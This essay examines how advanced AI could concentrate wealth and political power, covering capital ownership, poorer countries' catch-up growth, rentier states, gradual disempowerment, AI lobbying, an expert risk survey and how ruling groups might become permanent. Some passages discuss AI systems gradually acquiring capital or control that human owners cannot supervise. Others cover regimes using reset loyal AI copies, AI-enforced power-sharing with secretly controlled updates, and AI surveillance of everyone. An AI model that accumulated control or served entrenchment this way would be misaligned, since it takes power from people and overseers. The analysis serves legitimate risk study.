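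Good advice may also be worth more to the rich. If $1 million of computing finds investments that earn an extra percentage point, it brings in $10 million a year on a fortune of $1 billion, but only $1,000 on savings of $100,000. A fund that pools ten thousand such savers could afford the same research. Trammell and Patel agree that AI could narrow the gap in returns by making pooling easier or helping outsiders value private companies. But other forces could widen it, and they think it is unlikely to disappear. Part of the gap comes from American rules that bar most people without high incomes or $1 million in assets from many private investments, however good their advice.

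Equal returns alone would not stop wealth from concentrating. In the third row of the table above, both groups earn 5%, and the heavier savers still come to own half the wealth after 237 years.

### Would property law last?

All of this assumes that the law protects today's owners for generations. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd that AI could become so capable yet remain under human control and subject to property law as people understood it in 2025. He thinks it is more realistic that humans would lose control. If AI instead brings abundance, he expects people's understanding of property to change considerably. He also asks why anyone would mind not owning robots if robots met every material need.

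Other critics are blunter. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk and compares legal titles in a world of superintelligent AI to a claim of ownership written in crayon and waved at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, adds that property has not survived past changes of this size. The history of elites partly supports him, since emancipation ended the ownership of people in the American South, and land reforms in China and Japan transferred farmland within a few years.

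Trammell and Patel could answer that they are describing what happens without intervention, and that they want intervention. They propose high, progressive taxes on capital, which would be a large change in property rights. Mowshowitz makes this point against them, calling such taxes the "nice" way of not respecting property. Thompson, though, sees no need to deal with the problem now, when AI needs so much investment. His prediction that property rights will shift is therefore a weak reason for calm, since people have to change the laws and can change them in the owners' favour, as the English crown did when it reserved printing for the Stationers' Company.

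### Would AI systems become the owners?

Another objection is that people may lose their property even if property rights last. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares today's owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed huge investments, so they seemed well placed to own the new economy. But within one or two centuries they had become minor figures.

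Beren thinks the landowners failed for reasons that would apply again. The new wealth took unfamiliar forms, such as factories and railways, and came mostly from new firms that nobody could buy in advance. Industrialists knew what a site was worth for a factory and landowners, who knew farming, did not, so the industrialists kept much of the gain. AI systems would have an even larger knowledge advantage over human investors, so they would keep some of the value from each deal.

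If only 1% of human-owned capital passes to AI systems in each round of investment and none comes back, the human share after k rounds is 0.99^k. It falls to half after 69 rounds and below 1% after about 460. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, drew on Beren's argument in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay and predicted that the human share of capital would go to roughly zero. In that case turnover at the top would have continued, with AI systems as the next favoured group.

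The comparison with landowners has a serious weakness. The law let industrialists keep what they earned, but AI systems currently cannot own anything, so when one makes a profitable deal the money belongs to whoever operates it, much as a fund manager's gains belong mostly to the clients. Today's rich also own large parts of the AI companies, whereas the aristocracy didn't own the industrialists.

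Beren's argument depends on AI systems gaining either legal ownership or control in practice. Some people want to give them property rights, partly so that they have a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz thinks the economy would be awkward to run if AI systems did most of the business but could own nothing, and that if they could own property, they would end up with all the capital. People might lose control even without a change in the law. Shareholders already have trouble supervising managers who know much more about the company, and Beren expects the problem to be far worse with AI managers that are faster and cleverer than the owners. People could then still legally own an economy they no longer ran. But Beren sees little commercial reason to build AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and recommends not building them.

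Owning a smaller share would not necessarily make anyone poorer. If the human share halved while the economy grew tenfold, human owners would be five times as rich, and Beren expects most people to live better than they do now. A reader of the LessWrong essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that a peaceful handover need not be bad for someone whose moral concern extends to AI systems.

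## Whether poorer countries could still catch up

The favoured group can also be a country. Britain pulled ahead of the rest of the world during the Industrial Revolution, and other countries later caught up with or overtook it, much as newly rich families joined or overtook old ones. If nearly all income came from capital, the people of a country that owned little capital would be poor even if they shared it equally.

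### How countries have caught up

Catch-up growth is the tendency of poorer countries to grow faster by adding imported equipment and know-how to labour they already have. Poorer countries can copy existing methods, while rich countries mostly have to invent better ones to grow. A farm worker who moves to a modern sewing factory may produce several times as much without anyone inventing anything.

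East Asia has the best examples of poorer countries catching up. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) recounts that half a century ago, advisers told South Korea it was best suited to growing rice. The country instead promoted factories that made cheap goods for export. The factories brought in jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and practical knowledge, and companies gradually moved on to more complex products. Japan had done something similar earlier. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that its income per person rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1950 to about four-fifths in 1990.

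Trammell and Patel write that the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, but most of the evidence is less encouraging. Dev Patel, Arvind Subramanian and Justin Sandefur found in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (2021) that poorer countries had been catching up only since the mid-1990s, and slowly. Incomes converged by 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015, according to the Center for Global Development's *CGD in the News*. At that rate, an income gap takes about a century to halve.

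The three economists have since published *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (2026), because the trend reversed after 2010. According to *Is GDP a Kind of Factory?*, the writer David Oks thinks China's building boom explains the whole episode. China bought huge amounts of copper, iron, oil and soybeans from poorer countries, whose growth collapsed when Chinese demand slowed. *(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income Per Capita* (2025) finds that low-income countries made no progress relative to the average between 1970 and 2019, and that the gains came from middle- and high-income countries.

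Some of the narrowing also came from rich countries slipping back. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, attributes about a third of the convergence measured between 1960 and 2019 to this. His clearest example is Japan, whose growth slowed sharply after the early 1990s and never returned to its earlier pace. Countries can therefore leave the leading group as well as join it.

Automation would threaten a path to catching up that has worked very well for a few countries and hardly at all for the poorest. Where it worked, it relied heavily on giving workers more equipment and schooling. *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (2024) finds that, outside sub-Saharan Africa, these two things account for all the convergence between 1980 and 2019. The gap in productivity, meaning how much countries produce from the same equipment and skills, widened.

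### Why automation could end it

Korinek and Stiglitz show how automation could hurt a country that lives by selling its labour. They use the formula Y = K^a·L^(1−a), in which the wage is

wage = (1 − a) × (K/L)^a.

Automation raises a, because capital takes over some tasks from people. Suppose the world has 3 units of capital per worker and a rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output rises by 12%, but the wage falls by 7%. A country that owns no capital and exports goods made by its workers also loses 7% of its income. If the world had 20 units of capital per worker, the same change would raise the wage by 12%. For a small rise in a, the wage falls whenever capital per worker is below e^(1/(1−a)), which is about 5.3 when a is 0.4. The units are arbitrary, so the example shows only that the effect can go either way.

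The loss may be temporary, because owners would accumulate more capital, which would push wages up again. If capital and labour are the only inputs and the long-run interest rate doesn't change, workers must eventually gain. But the gain may go to the owners of land or minerals instead, and it disappears if machines can replace people completely. Some countries also could not wait for wages to recover. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a country that sells textiles and buys food, where a fall in export prices could leave workers unable to feed themselves.

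AI might stop or reverse the convergence of living standards between poorer and richer countries, though China may have moved far enough beyond cheap labour to be among the winners. A government can tax the winners from automation to compensate the losers if both live in the same country, but there is no world government to do this when the winners are in California and the losers are in Bangladesh.

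Full automation would remove the main reason for poorer countries to grow faster than richer ones. Suppose country R has 20 times as much capital per worker as country P, both use the same technology, and a is one-third. Under today's formula, R has only 2.7 times P's income per worker, and an extra machine earns 7.4 times as much in P as in R. Investors therefore have a strong reason to put machines in P, although weak courts, poor roads and a shortage of skills have often discouraged them.

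Suppose a rich country has 20 times as much capital per person as a poor one. If machines do all the work, income depends only on capital, and a machine earns the same in both countries, so the rich country has 20 times the income per person. If the two save the same fraction of their income, the rich country will always be 20 times as rich. Trammell and Patel therefore expect countries' relative incomes per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with.

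A poorer country might still host a lot of industry. Trammell and Patel point out that robot factories could go anywhere, including places with few or uneducated people. The factories' output would count towards the host country's GDP, but the profits would go to the owners, wherever they lived. Residents would gain only from rents, shares or taxes, and a country that taxed heavily might lose future factories to its neighbours.

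### Natural resources

Poor countries with valuable oil or minerals may do better than others. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states for the energy rather than the local workers. But natural resources make up only about 5% of world income, so the poorest countries would make little progress in catching up even if they owned all of them. They don't own all of them, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's, for example.

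AI could also reduce demand for some resources by helping industry use them more efficiently. Korinek and Stiglitz worry most about oil exporters that import their food. Their paper also gives a reason for optimism. If the owners of scarce resources end up with the gains from full automation, a poor country might eventually become rich, provided it had not sold its land and minerals to foreign investors.

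### Paying foreign companies for AI

Countries that import AI also have to pay for it. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) gives the example of an accounting firm that hands work to a foreign AI agent. The firm serves more clients per paid hour, but part of what local clients pay now goes abroad.

Suppose a task costs $10 when a person does it, and the supplier spends $2 to have its agent do it. If the supplier's bargaining share is a quarter, it charges $4, which covers its $2 cost plus a quarter of the $8 saving. The firm and its clients save $6, but the worker loses $10. The country is $4 worse off unless the worker finds something else to do worth at least $4.

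Levy Yeyati's results apply once wages have fallen to the level below which people stop working. Using Brazil's national accounts, he finds that if suppliers keep more than about 15% of the saving, wider use of agents in local services reduces the value the country produces, even if agents cost almost nothing to run. Residents might still consume more, since services would become cheaper. The threshold is higher for exporters, about 66%, because cheaper production lets them sell more abroad and earn the money to pay for the agents.

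Nobody has measured the share that suppliers keep, so these figures are not a forecast. They show why competition between AI companies matters so much to countries without their own. If competition pushes the price of an agent down towards the cost of running it, the supplier's share falls towards zero.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Even if poorer countries kept growing, the leader in AI might grow so fast that it produced nearly all of the world's output. Tom Davidson analyses this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and calls the conclusions tentative. His argument depends on AI and robots being able to do all work, so that a country can use its output to build more of them and produce still more. Growth could then keep speeding up, although Davidson notes that most economists do not expect a large acceleration.

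In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t).

Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts with output of 2 and another with 1, and k is 0.01. At first they grow by 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years the larger one produces 10 and the smaller one 1.7. After 49 years they produce 100 and 2. The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so something would have to slow its growth before then.

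Trade changes this result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they traded among themselves. A country or trading bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks one could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25% to about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

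No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would be expensive. The United States, for example, would have to work out for itself how to build ASML's chip-printing machines. Davidson replies that if every country's output fell by two-thirds, each country's share of world output would stay the same, and a fast-growing leader would soon recover. But countries seem unlikely to lose equally, because Europe and East Asia make some of the parts that are hardest to replace.

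Davidson finds copying a more convincing objection. Followers can reuse the leader's AI methods, buy its robots and take them apart, or steal its secrets. Most of the world's factories are also outside the United States, so American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build the first advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales.

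Davidson therefore thinks the leader could probably outgrow everyone else, but only if it made a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that expands today's limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists steps to keep America in the lead and quotes President Trump's promise to win the AI race, but refusing to sell to allies would go much further.

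A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets will be much easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because no human employees will know enough to leak them. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years could outgrow the rest of the world. Such secrecy is plausible for research methods but less so for products, which customers can take apart.

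Copying the leader's technology would protect Germany much better than it would protect a country with few factories. It stops the leader from pulling further ahead in technology but provides no capital. If machines do all the work, a country with the leader's technology and a twentieth of its capital per person still has only a twentieth of its income per person.

A lead in technology would not necessarily last, because progress would eventually reach its limits and other countries would catch up. Davidson thinks the leading country could use space to make its advantage permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead would keep nearly all the resources. If countries instead claimed space in proportion to their output, one with 60% of output would still have only 60% of the resources.

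Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, and thinks it unlikely. A company with $1 trillion of equipment would need nine doublings to overtake the world's $400 trillion. If its rivals caught up within nine months, its equipment would have to double every month. Davidson had estimated that each doubling would take about a year soon after AGI, but later came to see faster doubling as more plausible.

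### Countries without frontier AI

Countries that have no frontier AI company could lose access to the best models long before any country outgrew the rest of the world. Leicht gives three reasons for American companies to ration access: rivals can train on the models' answers, criminals can misuse the models, and computing power is scarce. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, the initial list included no foreign firms or governments. When Anthropic wanted to expand the list, the US government intervened. Later, in a dispute with the company, the Trump administration used export controls that effectively cut off global access to another leading model, Claude Fable 5.

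A two-month delay may not matter to someone drafting letters, but it matters much more in hacking or financial trading, where one side's AI competes directly with the other's and how good it needs to be depends on what the opponent has.

Leicht worries most that middle powers, such as the richer European countries, might respond by shutting out American AI to protect their own companies. Other local firms would then have to use worse AI, fall behind foreign competitors and ask for protection too. Japan and South Korea also protected young industries, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world, so they could reopen their markets later. An ageing country that grew more slowly than the leaders would find reopening harder each year. Its people might still become richer, but their exports would buy a shrinking share of what the world produced.

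AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries, according to *The Next Great Divergence*, a report by the UN Development Programme. But those countries have more than 80% of the world's people, and in many low-income countries only about 5% of people use AI. A clinic or school could gain a great deal from a free Chinese model even if its country never built any AI, but Leicht warns that Chinese companies seem to be growing less willing to give their models away.

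Some countries could bargain for access to AI. American companies need sites and electricity for data centres, and a host country could ask for guaranteed use of the AI that runs there. Others make things that AI companies cannot easily replace, such as Dutch chip-printing machines, Taiwanese chips and South Korean fast memory chips. Leicht thinks German, Italian and Japanese manufacturing and Indian medicine production could become equally useful, but does not expect any of these advantages to be permanent.

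Most of the poorest countries have nothing comparable to sell. They may be able to offer land and sunlight for data centres, but data centres create few jobs, so a host country would benefit mainly from whatever rent, tax or access to AI it negotiated before construction began.

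## How dependence on a few owners could weaken political checks

Rulers have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and people have used that need to win votes, schools and legal rights. If a few owners of AI could supply the work, revenue and weapons instead, citizens would have much less leverage over their governments. Countries without frontier AI face a similar problem with AI companies, because they can bargain only if they have something the companies need.

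### How workers won the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson, who modelled how Southern landowners regained informal power after the Civil War, argue in a 2000 paper and a later book that elites gave up formal power because they feared revolution. Workers can threaten a revolt only at certain moments, such as during a slump or after a lost war. The elite can offer them money then, but workers know the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The vote is a more believable offer because it is harder to take back.

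In a simplified version of their model, a successful revolt would be worth 10 a year to workers, and the elite can pay them at most 20 in any year. It pays only in years when a revolt is possible. If q is the fraction of such years, workers accept the payments when

20 × q ≥ 10,

or when a revolt is possible at least every other year. If it is possible only one year in five, the payments average 4 a year, and workers will revolt unless the elite gives them the vote. If a revolt is never possible, the elite has no need to offer anything.

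The theory implies that very well organised workers may get money but not political power. Acemoglu and Robinson point to Germany, where a strong labour movement won social insurance in the 1880s but parliament did not control the government until 1918. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in 2014 that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary unrest elsewhere, which also supports the theory. But fear of revolution can't explain every reform. British parties were competing for new voters in 1867, and women in many countries won the vote although nobody expected them to overthrow the state.

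Industrialisation made elites less afraid of democracy. Voters could divide up a landed estate, but a car factory can't make cars if it is broken up, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Employers also benefited from tax-funded schools. Meanwhile, elites became more afraid of refusing democracy because workers were moving to cities, where they could organise more easily.

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2021 that automation could remove these supports for democracy. Strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force if machines did the work and the fighting, and owners would gain nothing from an educated public. Owners would also have more to lose from elections, because a large class living on welfare might demand radical redistribution, and redistribution would disrupt production less than it does now. Garfinkel is unsure but would bet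 against democracy remaining common, since it has been common for only about two of the fifty centuries in which states have existed. That record is weak evidence, because industrial economies are just as recent.

Trammell and Patel also expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts, partly because people see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, and they treat this as good news. They may be right, but the easier it is for voters to take owners' wealth, the more owners gain by weakening voters' power. Much therefore depends on whether voters redistribute the wealth before owners weaken that power.

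### Oil revenue and AI revenue

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares advanced AI to oil. (Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, also wrote the earlier essay that warned of a "permanently static" society.) Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource instead of from taxing its people's work. Such a government has little financial reason to educate its citizens, because their skills add almost nothing to its revenue. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same reason to neglect people. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but nobody with money would gain by paying for the schools.

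Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and about 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply as large a share in other countries as oil does in those two, they would take it as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun.

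Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers share wealth when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan had faced a long rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people under advanced AI, because a ruler could stop sharing wealth once the danger passed, and AI surveillance would make revolts easier to prevent.

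Researchers disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and replied in 2011 that oil does not seem to make them more authoritarian, since many were dictatorships before they found any. Drago and Laine rely on a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

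Norway is the best-known example of a country whose democracy stayed strong after it found oil. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable and mostly honest officials, when it struck oil in 1969. By 2025 its oil fund held over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. This is encouraging for the United States and much of Europe, which were also democracies before AI became a source of income. But Norway still gets about 70% of its state revenue from other sources, much of it from people who work, so it does not show how a democracy fares when the government needs hardly anyone's labour.

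Qatar comes closer, because foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of its workforce. Qatari citizens are among the richest people in the world but have little say in government. In a 2024 referendum they voted to end legislative elections, after the country had held only one. The foreign workers have even less say, although the economy would stop without them. Being needed evidently doesn't give people a political voice if the government can send them home.

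The comparison with oil also fails because governments usually own the oil under their countries, so they receive the money first. AI revenue goes first to private companies, and governments have to tax it. An AI-rich state might therefore neglect its citizens while depending heavily on a few companies, which would give those companies' owners the bargaining power that workers once had.

### Governments that need fewer people

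*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from tax revenue to nearly everything people do for large institutions. People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions have always needed human workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

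Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Automated forces might carry out every order, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, the laws might become too complicated for people to challenge in court.

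Political checks could weaken without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to faster rivals, and a government that relies on human soldiers may fear a neighbour that does not. Families and employers then spend less on training people for jobs that AI will soon do, which makes people even easier to replace. Political opinion could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have been limited because communities that adopted them tended to fail, but AI systems could keep spreading an idea no matter how much it harmed the people who believed it.

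Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that a generous welfare state would solve the problem. Suppose a household now pays $20,000 a year in tax and receives $15,000 in public services. If it moved abroad, the government would lose $5,000 a year. After automation, the household pays no tax and lives on a public income of $60,000 a year. It may live better than before, but it would depend more on the state, and the government would save $60,000 a year if the household left. The government could also cut the payment without losing any tax revenue.

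*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible path but gives little evidence of how likely it is. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) compares this sort of pessimism to Karl Marx's. Marx saw real dangers in industrialisation, such as falling wages and the accumulation of capital, but wrongly expected a crisis. Property rights, freedom of contract and elected governments steered the early industrial countries away from the worst outcomes.

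That is good evidence that liberal institutions can adapt to changes nobody planned for. It is less reassuring about an economy without workers, because factory owners needed labour throughout the period, and Allen's model suggests that this need could have brought wages back up without political help. Trammell and Ho's point about today's welfare states is perhaps a better reply. But in those states, support for elderly and disabled people has the votes of relatives and future pensioners, most of whom still work.

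### Power without being needed

Trammell and Patel think people could keep political power after their labour had lost its value, because power may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed for production. They worry that AI could give too many people that ability, but hope a society could deliberately spread enough power for everyone to demand a say. They compare this to people going to the gym once their work no longer kept them fit.

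Kulveit replied in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that biological weapons, one of the threats the essay mentions, endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. He added that if citizens could coerce a government with such threats, it would have a strong reason to control its citizens more tightly or to want fewer of them. The second point seems especially strong, because ordinary citizens would also want protection from their more dangerous neighbours. Strikers could put pressure on a government without threatening anyone's life, and Trammell and Patel do not say what peaceful means would replace strikes.

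Owners would not necessarily be safe either. In the 2026 essay *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit observes that a property right is often just a row in a state's or company's database. It protects the owner only while someone is able and willing to enforce it. A government that no longer needed the consent of its soldiers or voters could take AI companies from their shareholders about as easily as it could ignore everybody else. Officials might then be the narrow group that benefits, instead of investors.

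### How a few people could gain control

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes three general routes to rule by a few in *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A small group might use AI to seize control of existing institutions. Economic forces might make some people rich enough to influence or bypass those institutions without seizing them. Or most people might lose the ability to understand what was happening and act together, because events moved too fast or powerful people spread confusion. Hadshar expects a combination to be more dangerous than any one of these, since wealth buys political influence, political control brings wealth, and a confused public is less likely to stop either.

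All the routes rely on AI making other people's cooperation unnecessary. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million workers. Employees who object to a project can resign, refuse or tell a journalist, which limits what their leaders can attempt. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined a United States that still held elections. In this scenario, candidates competed to offer the best handouts while a small group of oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment.

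Hadshar acknowledges that others who worry about this may see it differently. According to *New 80k problem profile*, which announced the guide, some fear rule by one person or a handful, while others also fear hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Among those who expect a deliberate seizure of power, some worry mainly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state.

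Most of today's powerful people would also lose if a few AI owners came to dominate, so they have a strong reason to resist. Rivalry between elites has sometimes helped everyone else. Some British landowners supported the 1847 law that limited working hours in textile factories, partly, contemporaries thought, to punish the mill owners who had campaigned against the Corn Laws. This protection weakens if the old elite owns part of the new one. Microsoft's shareholders, who indirectly own part of OpenAI, have less reason to fear its rise than landowners had to fear the mills. Rivals also have to notice a threat in time, and Hadshar is particularly worried that they might not.

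### AI companies' money in American politics

So far AI companies have sought influence by ordinary methods. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from less than $2 million for OpenAI and less than $1 million for Anthropic the year before. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $26 million.

AI companies and their investors have put much more into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state bill on AI safety. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates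 who want stricter rules.

These sums are small beside the roughly $15 billion that campaigns and outside groups spent on the 2024 federal elections, and some of the money pays for opposing sides. But AI's owners could afford far more. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, so 0.1% of the company was worth about seventeen times Leading the Future's initial funding.

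Lawmakers have sometimes resisted the companies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which several large technology companies had lobbied for. California then required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed Bores's bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after an agreement to cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

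This looks like a democracy in which companies have considerable influence but sometimes lose. It is a weak test of the larger argument because the American government still depends on its people. In 2024, income and payroll taxes on individuals supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and corporate tax about a tenth.

### How experts rank the danger

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI specialists about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers, over three rounds in late 2025. Participants rated the severity of risks within their expertise from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They also estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 under two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carried on as usual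 and one in which they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

The risk of "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" ranked fourth by severity, very close behind the top three.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
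| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Among all participants, 23.5% listed power centralization as one of the three risks that concerned them most. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

The exact order of the four risks means little because the margin of error around the 18%, from about 12% to 25%, overlaps with the estimates for the other three. The 18% is also not the chance of a dictatorship, since the study's definition of a catastrophe included both the collapse of democracy worldwide and a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output. The question also combined concentrated power with unequal benefits, so a participant who feared only unequal benefits could still give a high rating. Because the survey covered only the years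 to 2030, it is much better evidence that specialists take the danger seriously than that they expect any group's power to last.

Participants thought precautions would cut the risk from competitive races by more than half, but the risk from power centralization by only about two-fifths. One participant called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

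## Whether a ruling group could become permanent

A small group that took power with the help of advanced AI might still lose it, as almost every ruling group has so far. Rulers have died, picked successors who turned on them, fallen to coups and revolts, lost wars, or lost ground to people who made better use of a new technology. A permanent ruling group would have to avoid all of these, and AI might help it avoid each one.

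### Death and succession

According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that Joseph Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his life-extension programme had succeeded. Anders Sandberg, who has studied how dictators lose power, disagrees. Finnveden and colleagues cite his estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

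The average dictator is a poor guide to rulers like Stalin, because most lose power long before old age. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) reports that among authoritarian leaders since the Cold War who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31% died in office, 24% were removed by revolts and 10% by coups. Among those who had concentrated power in their own hands, 40% died in office. Longer lifespans would therefore matter most for the rulers who are hardest to remove.

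Long life alone would not keep a ruler in power permanently. A ruler who never aged but had a 3% chance each year of losing power in some other way would last another 33 years on average and have about a 5% chance of lasting a century. The yearly risk would have to be below 0.07% for the ruler to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

Ruling groups already usually survive the natural deaths of their leaders. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016) covers all 79 autocrats who died naturally in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime, meaning the group in power and its rules, was intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. Part of the gap probably arises because leaders of secure regimes are more likely to die in office.

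New leaders can change what a regime does. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, the Chinese Communist Party kept power while Deng Xiaoping opened the economy to private business. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both the Soviet Union and communist China. Very long lives would mainly preserve particular leaders and their ideas, since ruling parties often outlast their leaders anyway.

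Rulers need successors because they die, but a named successor can gather supporters and take over early. Nursultan Nazarbayev handed Kazakhstan's presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019, after 29 years in office, and kept much of his influence as head of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested his allies.

MacAskill thinks rulers could one day design their successors. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind into a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Parents might eventually choose even their biological children's preferences. People could also alter their own minds, so a political extremist could make their own loyalty to a party irreversible.

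A government made up of copies of Stalin might be less stable than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Stalin wanted to be in charge, and each copy might want to be the one in charge. The researchers therefore think AI systems built to share a goal would make a more stable government than copies of human minds.

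### Coups and revolts

Regime insiders have removed dictators more often than popular uprisings have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process. Insiders removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

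AI could reduce a ruler's need for insiders. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. An AI doing a general's work could be reset every day, so it would have little chance to become ambitious over time, as a human general might.

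Svolik argues that dictators and their allies keep falling out because no independent authority can enforce their agreements, and because violence is always available to settle a dispute. AI could conceivably become that authority. For example, ten rulers might build military systems that obey only orders approved by at least six of them, so that none could seize power by winning over the army. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such agreements could last indefinitely, even if all the parties came to regret them.

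The rulers would first have to trust whoever built the system for sharing power. If one of ten rulers secretly controlled its software updates, the other nine would have disarmed themselves. A failed attempt to share power could therefore leave one of the existing rulers in sole control.

Ordinary people could also revolt, and Finnveden and colleagues consider whether a regime could prevent this by assigning a human-level AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be $7 trillion a year, and an economy full of AI workers would be much larger than today's. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime could manage with far less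 surveillance, mostly to stop people from building powerful weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

### Rivals and new technology

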